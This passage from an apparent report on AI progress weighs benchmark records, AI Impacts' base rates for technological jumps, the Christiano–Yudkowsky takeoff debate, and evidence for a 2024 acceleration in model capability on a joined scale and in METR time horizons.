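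*Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues, 2021) is a smaller study, covering 25 benchmarks with about 2,000 results. According to Ott and colleagues, it found that most record-breaking gains came from long-standing collaborations between universities and large technology companies. The size and timing of a jump can therefore depend on which groups work on a benchmark, as they did when DeepMind started working on Go.

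### Why the collections say little about the 2000s

All three studies took their results from Papers With Code, an online database, so they are not independent. Ott and colleagues' data run from 2008 to the middle of 2021, so they include only the last two years of the 2000s. Erdil and Sevilla don't give a starting year for their data, which end in November 2021.

There is little data even for 2008 to 2012, because few of Ott and colleagues' benchmarks are that old. In 2020, the peak year, 1,100 image benchmarks and 432 text benchmarks had new results. A few text benchmarks existed before 2015, but researchers reported few new records on them. Adding a thousand newer benchmarks wouldn't help, since they would have no results from before 2012.

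Combining all the benchmarks by year could create a false acceleration. In Erdil and Sevilla's model, the typical first gain on a benchmark is 3.7 times as large as the tenth, so the average gain will rise in a year when researchers introduce many new benchmarks, even if progress on each one follows the same pattern as before. This may partly explain the cluster of large gains on text in 2018 and 2019.

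The database also over-represents recent work, so a lack of old records doesn't mean older methods had stopped improving. For the 2000s, the best evidence still comes from a few long-running tests, such as NIST's face recognition trials, the Switchboard calls and the Swedish chess ratings.

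## What forecasters infer from the 2010s

Some forecasters compare the records of the 2010s with the history of other technologies to estimate how often progress jumps. Others cite AlexNet, AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 when they argue about whether powerful AI will arrive gradually or suddenly.

### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts studied 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to book production. Twenty of the trends contained at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate, and 15 contained one equal to at least a century. Ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable in 1858 and nuclear weapons in 1945, produced robust jumps of at least a century. In an average trend, these large, robust jumps made up 1.4% of new results but 14% of all progress.

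These shares are probably too high, because the researchers looked for trends likely to contain jumps. But they covered some trends only briefly and may have missed jumps outside those years, which would make the shares too low.

The AI cases in the count are AlexNet and the Swedish chess ratings, neither of which reached the ten-year threshold. That is weak evidence about AI in general, because the threshold leaves out smaller jumps, which could matter a great deal in such a fast-moving field. The collection doesn't include Go, and its last major update was in April 2020, several months before AlphaFold 2's result.

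The kind of measure made a large difference.

| What the trend measured | Example | Trends | Jumps of ten years or more, per trend | Trends with a jump of a century or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of a product | Ship size | 16 | 4.6 | 11 |
| Technical feature | Light intensity | 8 | 1.0 | 3 |
| Performance of a product | Cotton ginned per person per day | 6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Other | Books produced | 8 | 0.6 | 1 |

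A feature is something desirable that isn't the main purpose of the work, while performance is close to that purpose. Benchmark scores probably count as performance, since researchers compete directly to raise them. If so, the overall rate of jumps is too high to apply to benchmarks, although six trends are too few to establish a separate rate.

Some jumps were also followed by faster progress. In 1987 a new material put the record temperature for superconductors 140 years ahead of its trend, and the record's growth rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year. The airspeed record jumped 19 years ahead of its trend in 1956, and its growth rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour a year. Several benchmark records similarly took a modest step in the 2010s and then kept improving quickly.

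AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* applies a base rate to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The paper calls this rate "extremely low", but bases it on about five verified jumps, far fewer than the 2020 count. It then looks for reasons to expect AGI to be an exception and finds none convincing. One possible reason is that intelligence might depend on a single simple algorithm, so finding it would bring an enormous gain at once. The paper replies that people have invented many simple things, and few of them caused jumps. Another is that developers could run huge numbers of copies as soon as one AGI existed. But that is true of all software, and a new program usually replaces one that is only slightly worse.

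In the same assessment, AI Impacts considers a claim that AlphaZero was a jump in one system's ability to play several games. It hadn't investigated the claim, but said that a substantial jump in recent AI, on a measure people had already worked to improve, would make it expect more such jumps. Protein prediction may meet that condition, though whether AlphaFold 2 counts as a substantial jump depends on which earlier trend it is compared with.

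### The case for smooth progress

The argument over whether advanced AI will arrive suddenly or gradually began before deep learning succeeded. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says the economist Robin Hanson once led the gradualist side, assuming the first advanced AIs would be uploaded human brains. Machine learning progressed much faster than brain uploading, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano became the main defender of gradual change with his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*.

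Christiano defines a "slow takeoff" as one in which the world's economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even in a slow takeoff the world economy would grow far faster than it has at any time in modern history.

His main argument is that before anybody builds an extremely capable system, somebody will be able to build a slightly worse one. The slightly worse system would be almost as valuable, so developers would have good reason to build and use it. Large jumps should therefore be rare wherever many people are trying hard to improve the same thing. He expects them mainly in young fields with little investment, or in qualities that nobody is trying to improve. The low rate of jumps in AI Impacts' performance trends fits this, though six trends are limited evidence.

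In exchanges published in 2021, Christiano described AlexNet as a prototype that changed researchers' opinions very quickly. Later deep learning systems brought larger gains that surprised people less, because the field was becoming an industry in which people had a clearer idea of what more money would buy.

Christiano thinks people overrate AlphaGo. By his estimate, Go programs had gained about one stone a year since 1980, and the version that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones better than the programs of about four years earlier, with one stone due to hardware, which is close to the trend. AlphaGo Zero was harder to fit to the trend. Christiano put it 3,200 Elo points above the best program of 2012. At 200 points a year, that is 16 years of progress, and it took five, so AlphaGo Zero came 11 years early. During the conversation he raised his estimate of how early it came from five or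 six years to about ten, after allowing for hardware and for ratings inflated by self-play. He still didn't regard this as a guide to AGI, because so few people had worked on Go before DeepMind did.

Christiano holds this view with moderate confidence. He gave a fast takeoff a probability of about 30%.

### The case for surprises

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepts that every invention has precursors but denies that small improvements in design must produce small improvements in results. One of his examples is a nuclear reactor, where each generation of neutrons sets off the next. If each neutron produces an average of 0.999 new ones, a million neutrons dwindle to about 45 after 10,000 generations. If each produces 1.001, which is about 0.2% more, they grow to about 22 billion.

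Yudkowsky's central example is human evolution. Human brains closely resemble chimpanzee brains, yet humans build spacecraft, so he infers that a fairly small change in design produced abilities that extended to a vast range of new tasks. Christiano answers that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for engineering, and that abilities that are not selected for can change abruptly. AI developers aim for usefulness, so he expects usefulness to rise more steadily. Yudkowsky replies that this explains away the one known case of general intelligence without giving evidence that AI will follow a smoother curve.

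Yudkowsky sees AlphaGo as support for his view because most of its components already existed, but a graph of Go strength would not have shown a series of slightly weaker programs leading up to it. He also distrusted measuring Go strength in stones, since someone looking back can always search for a unit that makes an event seem predictable. Christiano pointed out that the trend he used had been drawn up before AlphaGo.

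AlphaFold 2 is another of Yudkowsky's examples. It surprised specialists who had already been surprised by AlphaFold, and he credits the advance to DeepMind's skill in combining many known ideas. He says the first AlphaFold wasn't accurate enough to replace laboratory work, but AlphaFold 2 could begin to. On this view, an earlier system may have most of a later one's technology but almost none of its effect.

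### What the records can settle

Benchmark records can test the claims about size and timing. They support Christiano on AlexNet, whose lead was worth a few years of progress and came after neural networks had succeeded at recognizing digits and speech. They support him less on proteins, where one laboratory finished far ahead of everyone else in 2020 even though the field had many teams and a regular contest.

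Board games give some support to his claim about investment, since neural networks improved Go programs much more than the heavily refined chess programs. But this is one pair of games, and chess also started with better hand-written formulas. A stronger test would compare dozens of benchmarks by how much researchers spent on each before its largest gain.

Christiano's definition concerns economic output, which no benchmark of the 2010s measures. A superhuman Go program can arrive ten years early and leave the economy almost unchanged. A moderate rise in a score can have a large economic effect if it makes a system accurate enough to use. The effect also depends on prices, regulation and how long firms take to adopt a new tool. Yudkowsky expects these obstacles to keep AI's economic effects small until a system is powerful enough to get around them, so steady output in the meantime would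 fit his view as well.

The records also do not show what would happen if AI systems improved their own successors, because people designed and trained all the systems in them.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a bet on which they would take opposite sides. Christiano objected that Yudkowsky kept citing AlphaGo as a failure of the gradual view without naming a future result on which they disagreed. A prediction made in advance would be better evidence than either man's reading of AlphaGo, because neither could adjust the trend after seeing the result.

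### A suspected break in 2024

Newer data allow a test for a break across many tasks at once. Ho and colleagues write their S-curve as an equation that puts AI models and benchmarks on a single scale:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. If α is 2, a model with a capability of 2 would score 88% on a benchmark of difficulty 1 and 12% on one of difficulty 3. Researchers can use the scores of models tested on both benchmarks to estimate how much the benchmarks differ in difficulty. They can then compare an old model tested only on the easy benchmark with a new one tested only on the hard benchmark.

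The researchers used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and kept only models with results on at least four. The original GPT-4, from March 2023, has a capability of 1.60 on this scale, and GPT-5 has 2.65.

They then fitted two lines to the capability of the leading models, one before and one after a breakpoint. The best fit put the breakpoint in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before then and 0.689 afterwards, which is 1.95 times as fast and just below the doubling they had set as their threshold for detecting an acceleration.

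A result above the threshold would still have been weak evidence by itself. When the researchers simulated histories with no acceleration, their method wrongly detected acceleration in 38% of them on average, and in up to 54% under some conditions. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study. Newer benchmarks add uncertainty, because few models do well on them yet and the method probably overestimates their difficulty.

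The cause is also unclear. Ho and colleagues attribute much of the faster progress to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. But the fitted break comes several months before these models appeared, so either the date is slightly off or something else had already sped up progress.

METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures progress differently. Its time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues compare their break with METR's 2025 finding that the horizon's doubling time may have shortened from seven months to four in 2024. They also found that a model's capability predicts its horizon fairly well:

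time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

This formula converts their own two rates to doubling times of 6.4 and 3.3 months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) later reported a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days for the whole series since 2019.

| Series | Slower rate | Faster rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, as doubling times | 6.4 months | 3.3 months | 1.95 |
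| METR, 2025 | 7 months | 4 months | 1.75 |
| METR, January 2026 | 196 days | 89 days | 2.2 |

The doubling times agree partly because Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to METR's data. The similar ratios are more informative, although both groups tested many of the same models. METR's 196-day doubling time covers a period that includes the recent, faster years, so the last ratio probably understates the change. A correction in March 2026 has the opposite effect, because it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

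Epoch AI updates the joined scale as its Capabilities Index, in different units. With data to December 2025, the index showed growth of about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. With data to September 2026, it showed growth of 14 points a year since September 2024. The faster pace has therefore lasted about two years, which fits a change in slope rather than a single jump. The index uses the same method and much of the same data as the joined scale, so it doesn't independently confirm the break.

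The 2024 estimate shows a smaller change than ImageNet does. On the scale that corrects for S-shaped scores, the ImageNet record improved about three and a half times as fast after 2012 as it had between 2010 and 2011. But that ratio depends on a single earlier gain, while the 2024 estimate uses several years of models.

### A joined scale for 2000 to 2015

Nobody could build the same scale for the earlier period from published scores alone, because the systems were too specialised to take the same tests. A language model can be tested on mathematics, programming and general knowledge, whereas AlexNet could only classify images, and speech recognisers and Go programs were also limited to their own tasks.

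Without systems that take tests in both fields, the equation has no unique solution. Adding 5 to the difficulty of every speech test and to the capability of every speech recogniser wouldn't change any predicted scores. Researchers could also double the speech capabilities and difficulties while halving α, which would make progress in speech look twice as fast. They therefore couldn't tell whether speech or image recognition had improved more, or combine the two into one rate.

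A separate scale for each field is more realistic, and some of the scores needed to link different tests exist, such as AlexNet's on both the 2010 and 2012 photographs. Researchers would need many more such pairs, especially from before 2010. They could get them by running old programs on later tests, if the code and original training data survive. Each field would also need results from most years, without gaps like the one in telephone speech after 2004.

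Averaging the separate scales could also make several breaks look like one gradual acceleration. If progress sped up in speech recognition in 2011, image recognition in 2012, translation in 2015 and grammatical analysis in 2018, the average would speed up a little at each date.
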